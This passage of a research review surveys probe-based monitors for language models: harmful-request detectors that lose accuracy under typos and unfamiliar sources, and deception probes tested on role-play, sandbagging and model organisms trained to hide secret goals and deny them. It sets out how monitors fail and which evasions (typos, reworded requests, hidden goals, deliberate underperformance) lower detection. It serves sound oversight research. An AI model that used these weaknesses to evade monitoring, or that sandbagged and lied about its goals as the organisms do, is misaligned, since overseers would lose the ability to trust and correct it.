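The damage depends on where the typo is. A mistyped token rotates the activation at that position by 43° to 56°, but the effect shrinks to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. Typos near the end of a message therefore hurt a probe that reads only the end. Probes that combined readings from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. They did worse when every second word had a typo. One that averaged the outputs of a small neural network then lost 16.8 points, while the simple linear probe lost 6.9.

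David and colleagues tried two fixes that keep the linear probe. Training it on misspelled texts brought detection on texts with typos back to 93.8%. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, and reading the probe at the end of that text, raised detection to 98.7%. The second fix works because it moves the reading away from the typos, and it took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request.

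Unfamiliar sources reduce detection much more than typos do. When the team tested the same kind of linear probe on each dataset after training it on the others, it caught an average of 38.9% of malicious texts at a 1% false positive rate, even with a new threshold for each dataset. That average covers the seven datasets that contain both harmless and malicious texts, with results ranging from 0.5% on AgentDojo to 93.5% on SafeGuard. The AgentDojo figure is uncertain because that dataset has only about 50 harmless texts for setting a threshold. Adding typos lowered detection by only another 3.5 points, partly because the probe already caught very little on some datasets.

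### Wider training data and a second classifier

Defenders of probes can argue that the worst results come from training on one harmful and one harmless dataset, which nobody should do for a real monitor. The published figures partly support this argument. Wang et al. and David et al. both tested classifiers that use last-layer activations from the end of the message in Llama-3.1-8B, with a default cutoff. Each figure in the bottom row comes from a separate probe, tested on a dataset that was left out of its training.

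| Training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Harmless Dolly texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| 28 datasets | 96.0% | 43.0% | 0.2% |

The setups differ in other ways too, but the training data probably explains at least part of a change this large. Probes trained on wider data catch far more AdvBench requests and raise fewer false alarms, but they still miss most HarmBench requests. The average of 38.9% also comes from probes trained on 28 datasets, so broader training data alone doesn't solve the problem. A few labeled examples from the service itself may help more than another public dataset.

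A probe can also be combined with another classifier. McKenzie and colleagues sent the texts with the least certain probe scores to a language-model classifier and averaged the two scores. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judged 40% of the texts, the mean AUROC was the same as when it judged all of them. Adding some classifiers that were worse than the probe still improved the results, which suggests that they and the probe make different mistakes. The combined system never beat the best classifier, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but came close with a fraction of the computation. The team didn't report the combined system's detection rate at a fixed FPR.

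A second classifier is well suited to correcting false alarms about bread and Python processes, but it has to be accurate. On Llorente-Saguer's test data, the safety classifiers WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 caught 99.6% and 93.2% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, but ShieldGemma, with 9 billion parameters, caught only 30.4%. A second classifier also can't catch harmful requests that the probe doesn't pass on, and there may be many of these if the kind of attack is unfamiliar.

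### What balanced test sets leave out

Half the texts in the test sets of McKenzie and colleagues are high-stakes. If such texts are rare in live traffic, a much larger share of the alarms will be false than in the tests. The balance also affects which texts they treat as uncertain, because they pick those with scores closest to the median. In a balanced set the median lies between the two groups, but in ordinary traffic it would be the score of a typical harmless message. They say they wouldn't recommend this method for a real service.

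Removing ambiguous texts also makes the test easier. A service can't discard conversations whose stakes are unclear, and these are the most likely to score near the threshold.

An operator also can't learn from a test set how common each kind of harmless text will be. At the default cutoff, David and colleagues' linear probe flagged 0.5% of the Alpaca dataset when trained without it, but 99.6% of APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. Most of the tests use short chat messages, but Google found serious failures on very long prompts.

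Attackers change their wording once they learn what gets through, which a fixed test set doesn't capture. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found that their probe could miss a request for "responsible money laundering". Asking for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before asking for ways to harass people on the street also lowered the probe's score. Anyone can try such tricks, or add a few typos, without access to the model's activations.

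Reviewers can measure the missing false-positive rate on live traffic fairly easily by reading the flagged messages and counting the harmless ones. The detection rate is much harder to measure because nothing marks the harmful messages that the probe missed. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about a million randomly chosen messages to find 100 harmful ones and see how many the probe had caught.

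## Deception probes tested on other kinds of lying

People usually train a deception probe on one artificial kind of lying, such as statements about simple facts made under an instruction to deceive. Operators want it to catch other kinds too, such as an AI agent hiding a mistake or a model failing a test on purpose. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, using contrasting instructions in one version and simple role-playing scenarios in another. They reported AUROCs above 0.96 on transcripts in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Probes have since done much worse in tests on a wider range of lies.

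### Sixteen types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard contrastive probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers by Gemma 2 9B and got a mean AUROC of 0.689. They suspected that the sets contain quite different behaviors. To test this, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception listed in a 1991 National Academies book on human performance. The concealment pair tells the model either to be open about the basis for its claims or to hide how it knows things. The pair for lying under pressure tells it to give either the inconvenient truth or the more favorable answer. Other pairs cover white lies, bluffs, evasion, invented sources and half-truths. The researchers trained one probe for each pair and kept the rest of the method the same, including the facts the model recites.

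On every test set, at least one of the 16 probes beat the standard one, but the gain varied greatly. The table shows five of the ten sets.

| Test set | What the deceptive model does | AUROC of the standard probe | AUROC of the best of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Tries to convince a user of something, with instructions to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
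| MASK, doubling down | Repeats a lie about a known fact when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | Underperforms on a test of its abilities | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | Lies about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

On the last set, the standard probe usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies. The probe for lying under pressure did best on that set, while concealment probes worked well on sandbagging. With the best probe for each set, the mean AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.721 for a single probe chosen in advance.

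The probe that scores best out of 16 may do so partly by luck. Natarajan and colleagues therefore split each test set in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, which suggests that much of the gain is real. They also had a model write new test sets for each of the 16 types, to see whether an operator could choose a probe knowing only the type. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 sets but was among the top three on only 8. Many probes did well on some sets, such as the one for evasion.

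Six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave very similar scores, with a correlation of about 0.85. The deception probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for invented sources.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an operator should decide which kind of deception matters most and train a probe for it, instead of looking for a universal detector. They also suggest combining several specialized probes, but this is hard at a low false-positive rate (FPR). In the equal-spread model, a probe matched to the type of lie (AUROC 0.797) catches about 12% of lies at a 1% FPR, and the standard probe (AUROC 0.689) catches about 5%. An operator who doesn't know which type of lie to expect might run four probes, one from each group. To guarantee a total FPR of at most 1%, each probe can have an FPR of only 0.25%. The matching probe then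 catches about 5% of lies, about the same as the standard probe running alone at a 1% FPR. The loss would be smaller if the probes raised false alarms on the same texts, or if several of them caught the same lie.

### Targeted instructions on other models

Natarajan and colleagues tested the 16 types only on Gemma 2 9B. When Cooney and colleagues used the more varied pairs on many more models, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Their test set has about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. To make the models lie, they used 64 system prompts, which include direct orders, role-play and pressure. The threshold flags 1% of everyday answers. If the probe also flags 1% of honest trivia answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 means that it catches about 69% of lies.

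Some individual models changed a lot, which the medians don't show. Of the 32 models in the detailed results, 10 improved, 19 got worse and 3 stayed the same. Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 0.84 to 0.92, while the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82. Even Gemma 2 9B, on which Natarajan and colleagues had developed the method, fell from 0.77 to 0.73.

These results don't refute the case for matching probes to types of deception, because Cooney and colleagues used the varied pairs as general training data and tested the probe on many kinds of lies at once. Natarajan and colleagues also found little benefit from a single probe. But the large swings mean an operator can't assume that instructions that help on one model will help on another.

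Cooney and colleagues also found a kind of lie that the standard probe missed almost completely. In the system prompt, they told Qwen 3.5 27B the user's gender and instructed the model to deny knowing it. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.68, from 0.91 on the trivia lies, and its balanced accuracy was 0.50, the same as a monitor that never raises an alarm. The probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, even though it was trained only on lies about cities. Asking the question may bring out something that different lies have in common.

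*AgentDecept* (2026) describes separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in AI agents that use tools. On runs by Google's Gemini, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 18.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% FPR and 56.8% at 2%. The equal-spread model would predict about 71% at 1%. The two measured detection rates would fit a test with as few as 37 deceptive runs, so they are probably imprecise. The 1% FPR was also measured on single neutral turns, so the rate for whole honest runs is probably higher.

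The probe in that study read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, while that model processed transcripts of Gemini's work. The probe therefore had no direct access to Gemini's internal representation of what was true, only to GLM's representation of the transcript.

### What Liars' Bench covers

Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on several kinds of lies. It covers six scenarios, some with models that lie because of a prompt and others with models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that Kretschmar's team found balanced accuracy near chance in many settings, both for contrastive probes and for a method that asks the model unrelated questions.

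Three of the settings need no special training:

- In Instructed Deception, the model's instructions tell it to deceive.
- In Convincing Game, the model tries to convince a user of something. This is the set on which the standard probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.984.
- In Harm Pressure Choice, the model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. If it answers correctly when the question looks harmless but wrongly when the question looks harmful, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie.

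The third setting is closest to how a deployed model might behave without instructions to lie, but its labels are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety training to check the answers that the benchmark treats as correct. Its output contradicted those answers in 13% of the cases labeled honest and 34% of those labeled as lies. If all of those labels are wrong, a perfect lie detector would score only 76.5% balanced accuracy, the average of 87% and 66%. The checking model can be wrong too, and Cooney and colleagues don't know how much the label errors affect published results. Still, a poor score in this setting is partly due to wrong labels.

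Labeling problems alone are less likely to explain the near-chance results in the other settings, and researchers are still trying to improve on those results. In July 2026, 19 teams spent a month building lie detectors for a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench, according to EleutherAI, an AI research group that took part.

### Moving a probe between datasets on Gemma 3

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) investigated why probes fail on new kinds of deception. Kumar used four sizes of Gemma 3, an open Google model, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and three datasets: factual questions that the models were told to answer honestly or falsely, role-playing scenarios, and answers from MASK that contradict what the model seems to believe. Kumar left out a fourth dataset, on sandbagging, because the models rarely followed the instruction to underperform.

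The probes were almost perfect on new questions from the first dataset, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model size. Kumar had decided in advance that if deception has a single direction, a probe trained on any one dataset should reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the others, but the probes failed this test.

Kumar tested whether the probes transfer poorly because different datasets need different layers, comparing three versions of each transfer on the two larger models. The first used the probe at its own best layer, the second applied the same weights at the new dataset's best layer, and the third retrained the probe at that layer on the old data. On balance, the changes lowered the AUROC by 0.048 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 on the largest. Gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. Choosing a different layer therefore doesn't solve the problem, and Kumar concludes that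 the datasets need different directions.

A second experiment measured how many directions the deception signal occupies within one dataset. It used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, in descending order. A probe limited to the first component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, depending on the model. With five components it was 0.91 to 0.99, and with 50 it was at least 0.99. Kumar takes this as evidence that models do not represent deception along a single direction.

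This second experiment seems to be weaker evidence than the transfer test about whether different kinds of deception share a direction. A probe that uses 50 components still computes one weighted sum, so it uses a single direction in the full space of activations. The result shows only that this direction differs from the one in which the activations vary most, which is unsurprising because topic and wording probably cause more variation than honesty does.

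Changes in style also made the probes much less reliable. When the models answered as a pirate, in Shakespearean English, in slang or in one of five other styles, the mean AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the largest. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the AUROC on the other four rose to 0.979 and 0.983, respectively. The probes had apparently relied on features of neutral prose, and moderate variety in the training data was enough to stop this.

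However, the added styles used the same sort of question and the same instruction to lie, so they aren't evidence that more variety would help a probe generalize from factual lies to sandbagging. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers in this dataset may not be false, because the models sometimes answered correctly after being told to lie. The probe may therefore detect the instruction more than the lie.

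### Fiction, role-play and inconvenient truths

Probes can also flag text that isn't deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues saw the same false alarms on fiction when they ran the standard probe. In a test posted on the AI Alignment Forum in June 2024, an earlier probe reacted even to correct answers about code and honest descriptions of common misconceptions. Confusing fiction with lying is understandable, since both involve making things up, but correct answers about code have little in common with lies.

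Probes can also flag truthful answers. In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully. The standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on overt lies correctly does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

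In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this kind of confusion more systematically. They had three models play 15 characters who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered about 100 questions per character, once in that role and once as an ordinary assistant. The team kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly, which left 8,916 question-answer pairs.

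Most earlier probes separated the two kinds of answers fairly well. But only the false answers followed a system prompt to play a character, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing that prompt. To rule this out, the team also put the truthful answers after the character's prompt, as if the character had given them.

In another test, the truthful answer disobeys the formatting instructions. The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, is in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, is in square ones. A probe that detects disobedience rather than lying will flag the correct answer. The table shows the AUROC for probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

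| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
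| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The team's own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the fifth row had by far the largest training set, with almost 130,000 replies, but did worst on the obedience test. More data can't stop a probe from relying on a false cue if that cue always appears with the label. Disobedience is such a cue in most training data, because companies train models to be honest, so a lie is also a kind of disobedience.

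This may also explain the AUROC of 0.374 on MASK. When a role calls for a lie, answering honestly is disobedient, so a probe that responds to disobedience will score the honest answer higher than the lie.

To break the link, von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple true and false statements, and added questions where the model had to lie to follow the system prompt. After such training, the probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its AUROC of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because the training data contained no characters. Across all three models, its AUROC on the characters never fell below 0.90. The team reports only AUROC, so it is unclear how many falsehoods the probe would catch at a 1% FPR. The questions also have short yes-or-no answers, so they don't test for lies by omission.

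The study treats a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the same model would say as an ordinary assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues argue that users receive the same false information whatever the model's reason, but Natarajan and colleagues expect companies to want probes that ignore harmless role-play. Which position is reasonable depends on the service. A medical chatbot that slips into the role of a medieval physician is dangerous, but on a storytelling site the same text is what the user asked for. An operator has to choose a definition before labeling the training data, because it determines whether an alarm on role-play counts as a success or a false positive.

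When a model plays a character, the readings of some truth probes shift toward what the character would believe. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (November 2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The readings of truth probes moved in the same direction. A monitor that relies on such a probe could miss a false statement that fits the role.

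Ghosh also removed the truth directions from the models' activations, which reduced the effect on their answers by at most 13%. The probe apparently detected something that accompanies the false answer but does little to produce it. Marks and Tegmark did change models' answers by altering activations along a truth direction, but they used simple statements without a role. A monitor can still work by detecting only a side effect of lying, if that side effect is reliable. Ghosh is fairly confident of the shift in the readings but less sure of the mechanism.

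Probes for things other than truth may have the same problem. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the character they play. It warns that probes built on the default assistant may get worse as a model moves away from that role.

### One direction or narrow training data

There are two main explanations for these failures. A model may have no single direction for deception, so that no linear probe can catch every kind, and an operator would have to run several. Or a shared direction may exist, but the usual training data are too narrow for a probe to find it, in which case an operator would collect better data for one probe.

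The data mixture used by von Klinski and colleagues and Kumar's training on several styles both support the second explanation, because each repaired a linear probe by changing only its training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) report that even narrow data can contain a signal that carries over. They fitted a probe to only a few principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the training data. With the right components, the probe did almost as well on three unfamiliar deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. An ordinary probe gave heavy weight to components that reflected surface features of its own training data.

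The right components are hard to find without labeled examples of the new kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast looked like deception in general. On reports about insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best selection of components, but it closed only 25% on sandbagging.

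Other evidence suggests that training on varied lies isn't enough for a detector to catch other kinds. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues describe about 200,000 examples of lies and honest answers from 12 settings, including flattery, sandbagging and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half the types to judge whether a transcript contains a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, and combining more datasets didn't help.

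These detectors were fine-tuned models rather than linear probes. Fine-tuning can change how a model processes the whole transcript, so the limits of a linear probe's weighted sum can't be the only reason that lie detectors fail on new types of lies. The labels may be part of the problem, since about 25% of them changed when GPT-5 checked them. Some of the "lies" may also be unknowing, because a model that picks an answer based on a hidden marker and then gives another reason may have no access to the real cause.

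Current evidence suggests that narrow training data explain much of the trouble probes have with style, obedience and role-play when the lie is a plain false statement. They are a less convincing explanation for why a probe trained on one behavior, such as stating a falsehood, fails on a very different one, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten behaviors. This doesn't show that the behaviors share a direction, and some of those probes may have learned quirks of the dataset. No one has yet shown that a single linear probe can detect all of these behaviors without training on examples of each.

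For now, similarity to the training examples is probably the best guide to what a probe will catch. Hopkins and colleagues could hardly detect sandbagging with detectors trained on other types of lies. But a detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, and both groups of models were hiding an ability. An operator worried about models hiding dangerous abilities would therefore benefit more from collecting examples of models hiding harmless ones than from adding more false statements on topics such as cities and whales.

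## Probes tested on models trained to hide what they believe

Most of the lies in the tests so far came from models told to lie. A model that learns a secret in training and then denies it is closer to what a company would worry about, because nothing in the conversation reveals the secret. To test a probe on such a model, researchers first have to train the model and then show that it believes what it denies.

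### When a false statement is a lie

Training a model to say false things doesn't necessarily make it lie, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model (trains it further) to say that the sky is green. Cooney and colleagues point out that the model may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But it may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the words as a reflex, without registering them as false. In either of these last two cases, a probe that raises no alarm is right, but a test that labels the statement a lie will count this as a miss.

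Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in 2025 that this problem affects many model organisms, which are models trained to show a known bad behavior so that researchers can test detectors on them. Cooney and colleagues then reviewed seven families of openly available organisms and found little evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say. For three of the families, the developers had checked only the models' behavior. One of these teams trained models to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

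Many of these organisms are based on Llama-3.3-70B, which often describes itself wrongly even without special training. It answered yes when Cooney and colleagues asked whether it had a hidden objective. When they asked about four secret behaviors it had never learned, it confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. If a model can't tell whether it has a hidden goal, its denial may be an honest mistake.

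Anthropic describes a way to check what a model believes about ordinary facts, which is to ask a question neutrally and then again under pressure, such as a threat or a role-play. If the answers conflict, the second may be a lie. This doesn't work for a model trained to always deny its secret, because it gives the same denial when asked neutrally. Researchers can instead check whether the model acts on the secret belief when asked about something else.

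Any check that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way to detect the lie. A test set of verified lies therefore contains only lies that another method can detect, and these may also be easier for a probe to detect.

### Thirteen models that reveal the secret in their reasoning

Cooney and colleagues made their own model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, both of which write out their reasoning before they answer. For each secret, the team wrote a system prompt that described the behavior and told the model to deny it. The model answered about 2,000 synthetic questions with that prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the answers. The team then fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers without the prompt.

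Each organism has one of seven secrets. For two of the secrets, the model assumes that the user is a woman (in one) or a man (in the other) and denies knowing the user's gender. For a third, it deliberately makes mistakes in math when the question is in English. For the other four, it invents citations about AI safety, avoids helping with requests that could harm animals, flatters people who seem to work at Anthropic, or subtly promotes itself over other AI models. One of the two Qwen models didn't learn one secret reliably, which left 13 organisms.

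When asked about the user's gender, the first of these organisms reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then denies it. The team kept only the answers in which the reasoning showed the belief. But the organisms had also learned this reasoning from the training texts, so they might just be repeating it.

The team therefore tested the gender organisms on new tasks. One asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, where the French verb and adjective endings differ for a man and a woman. The organisms acted on the gender they had learned in 60% of such cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. An earlier organism that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The math organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new math questions. These results are fairly good evidence that the organisms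 have the beliefs, although not that every denial is a lie.

### A weaker ranking and a badly placed threshold

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues tested probes on trivia lies that 31 models were instructed to tell. The probes generally detected lies better in more capable models. The contrastive probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on a small Qwen model and 0.95 on several larger ones. This pattern didn't extend to the models trained to hide what they believe.

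The team trained a new probe for each organism and again set the thresholds at 1% on Alpaca. The table shows the medians. The last detector measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each statement, without using activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
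|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The drop for the follow-up probe, which reads the answer to "did you lie", is probably larger than the medians show. Its balanced accuracy was 0.93 and 0.88 on prompted lies by the two Qwen models before they were trained to hide what they believe.

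The contrastive probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to guessing, although its AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance. In the equal-spread model, a probe with that AUROC would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.68 if its threshold were halfway between the two groups. So the probe ranked the answers less well than before, and its threshold was also poorly placed. If it still flagged 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of lies.

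Part of this loss comes from the strict target of a 1% false-positive rate. With an AUROC of 0.75, even a perfectly calibrated threshold would catch only 8.5% of lies in the equal-spread model, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. An operator could catch more lies by accepting more false alarms.

However, the follow-up probe had the same median AUROC as the contrastive probe and a much higher balanced accuracy, equivalent to catching about 31% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. The difference must come from the shape of the score distributions or where the threshold fell. One possible reason is that the follow-up probe always scores a one-word answer to the same question, in both calibration and testing. The contrastive probe averages over whole answers, and a test answer about the model's own secrets differs greatly from an Alpaca calibration answer about cooking or grammar.

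The contrastive probe had already missed denials about the user's gender from an ordinary model told to lie, so training the model to hide its beliefs can't be the only reason the probe failed. The follow-up probe had done well on those denials, so its performance probably did suffer because of the training.

A language model that read the model organisms' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors this method because the test includes only lies that the reasoning reveals. The method also stops working if a model learns to keep the secret out of its reasoning.

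Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly help auditors as one tool among several, a use for which a moderate signal is enough. They consider it far out of reach for a company to claim that its model is at least 95% likely not to have a certain hidden goal. Their model organisms may also be too easy to catch, because they learned from answers written under a prompt and may still resemble prompted models. Models that start lying for other reasons may represent their lies differently.

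### A larger dataset and larger probes

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the AI safety research organization FAR.AI reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*, partly on the same organisms. They trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, each with its own topic or format.

They built the training data mostly from falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript alone, such as a model reporting that a tool worked after it returned an error. Anyone can label such a statement without knowing what a particular model believes, so the team could use the same transcripts for every model. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. They wanted to know whether a probe trained on these falsehoods also detects lies that can't be identified from the transcript.

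About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". After a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is honest; after a truthful answer, the reverse is true. The label depends only on whether the last reply is honest, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the model lied earlier.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe, which all read the same six layers. The linear ensemble has a separate linear probe for each layer and averages their results. The MLP ensemble replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. Both ensembles read a single token at the end of the text. The covariance probe reads all tokens in the last question and answer, and uses both the averages of its features and how they vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information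 across tokens and layers.

To score a text, the team usually adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and runs the probe twice, once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". If the earlier statement was a lie, "Yes" would be a lie too. The score is the difference:

contrast score = z(Yes) − z(No)

For a single linear probe, the contrast score is w · (h_Yes − h_No), where h_Yes and h_No are the activations at the end of each reply. The constant b cancels, along with anything the conversation adds equally to both activations. Suppose a harmless story gives readings of 3.0 for "Yes" and 2.8 for "No", while a lie in a dull business chat gives −1.0 and −3.0. A threshold of 1 on the "Yes" reading alone would flag the story and miss the lie. The contrast scores are 0.2 and 2.0, so the same threshold applied to them classifies both correctly. In the linear ensemble, the cancellation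 is only approximate because the ensemble converts the readings to probabilities before subtracting.

The method needs two extra passes over a short reply, but the monitored model doesn't have to generate any text. It also removes a confounder that affected earlier probes, because a fictional setting or an unusual style affects both replies.

### When the larger probes help

In two sets of tests on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's request, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The strongest language models that read only the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976. The table shows how many steps each probe caught on two of the largest open models in the first set of tests, counting from the step where the sabotage began.

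| Probe | Learned weights (Kimi K3) | Caught at 1% FPR, Kimi K3 | Caught at 1% FPR, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 43,000 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| MLP ensemble | 11.0 million | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Covariance probe | 5.5 million | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial probe | 8.1 million | 61.2% | 29.9% |

The covariance probe caught almost four times as many steps as the linear ensemble on Kimi K3, but clearly fewer on Nemotron-3 Ultra, so a larger probe is not always better at a low false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the same harmless steps they used to measure the false-positive rate, so an operator who has to set the threshold beforehand may not get a rate of exactly 1%.

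The larger probes had a clearer advantage on lies that a reader couldn't recognize from the transcript. In one test, a model answers an exam question the same way ten times out of ten, then changes its answer after a hint. The team set each threshold to flag 5% of honest texts held back from FIBS, and removed the model's reasoning from the transcript. On all but the smallest models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the changed answers and flagged at most 7% of honest ones. The linear and MLP ensembles never caught more than 42%. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, the axial and covariance probes flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers, which would make them useless for those models.

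Another test used models from Chinese developers, which often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. These models weren't trained for the experiment, so they are closer to a real case than the model organisms are. On Kimi K3, the axial and covariance probes caught every deceptive answer at the 5% threshold, while the MLP ensemble caught 43% and the linear ensemble caught 17%. None of the four flagged an honest answer.

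This test is easier than it looks because the team used only answers that another language model rated clearly false or fully truthful, leaving out 81% to 92% of all answers. A probe could also partly rely on the topic, since each model's honest answers came from between 2 and 22 questions. Even a clearly false answer doesn't establish what the model believed.

### Denying a hidden goal

*Telling FIBS* tests probes on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so its denials are lies while the other model's are honest. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

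Hollinsworth and colleagues made the lying organism in this comparison themselves. It recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers who ask about renting graphics processors, and denies having this goal. The researchers also tested seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues, all based on the newer Qwen model. They asked each organism about its own goal and about other organisms' goals. The table shows how well the probes separated the lies from the honest denials, again without the reasoning.

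| Hidden behavior | AUROC, linear ensemble | AUROC, axial probe | Lies caught by the axial probe at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Avoids harm to animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 50% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 48% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 37% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 25% |
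| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 17% |
| Underperforms at math | 0.62 | 0.63 | 5% |

The 94% is far from typical, since the axial probe caught at most half of the lies on each of the other organisms, and its median over all eight was 40%. The thresholds were also easier than a real monitor's, because the team set each one using honest denials from the organism being tested. The team's conclusion that the probes are "highly effective" on the organisms of Cooney and colleagues fairly describes most of the AUROCs, but not the detection rates.

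Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully worked about as well as using the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues put this question to each organism and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This comparison, which needs no trained probe, had a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught 39% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate. Evidently, an organism that denies its goal can still give confessing a slightly higher probability when it has lied than when it has told the truth. Anyone who proposes a probe for this purpose should show that it outperforms this comparison.

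The result for the math organism is the hardest to explain. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies having one, so the probe may be right to give a low score. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also caught only 6% of these lies. When the conversation already included an example of the organism making a deliberate math mistake, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

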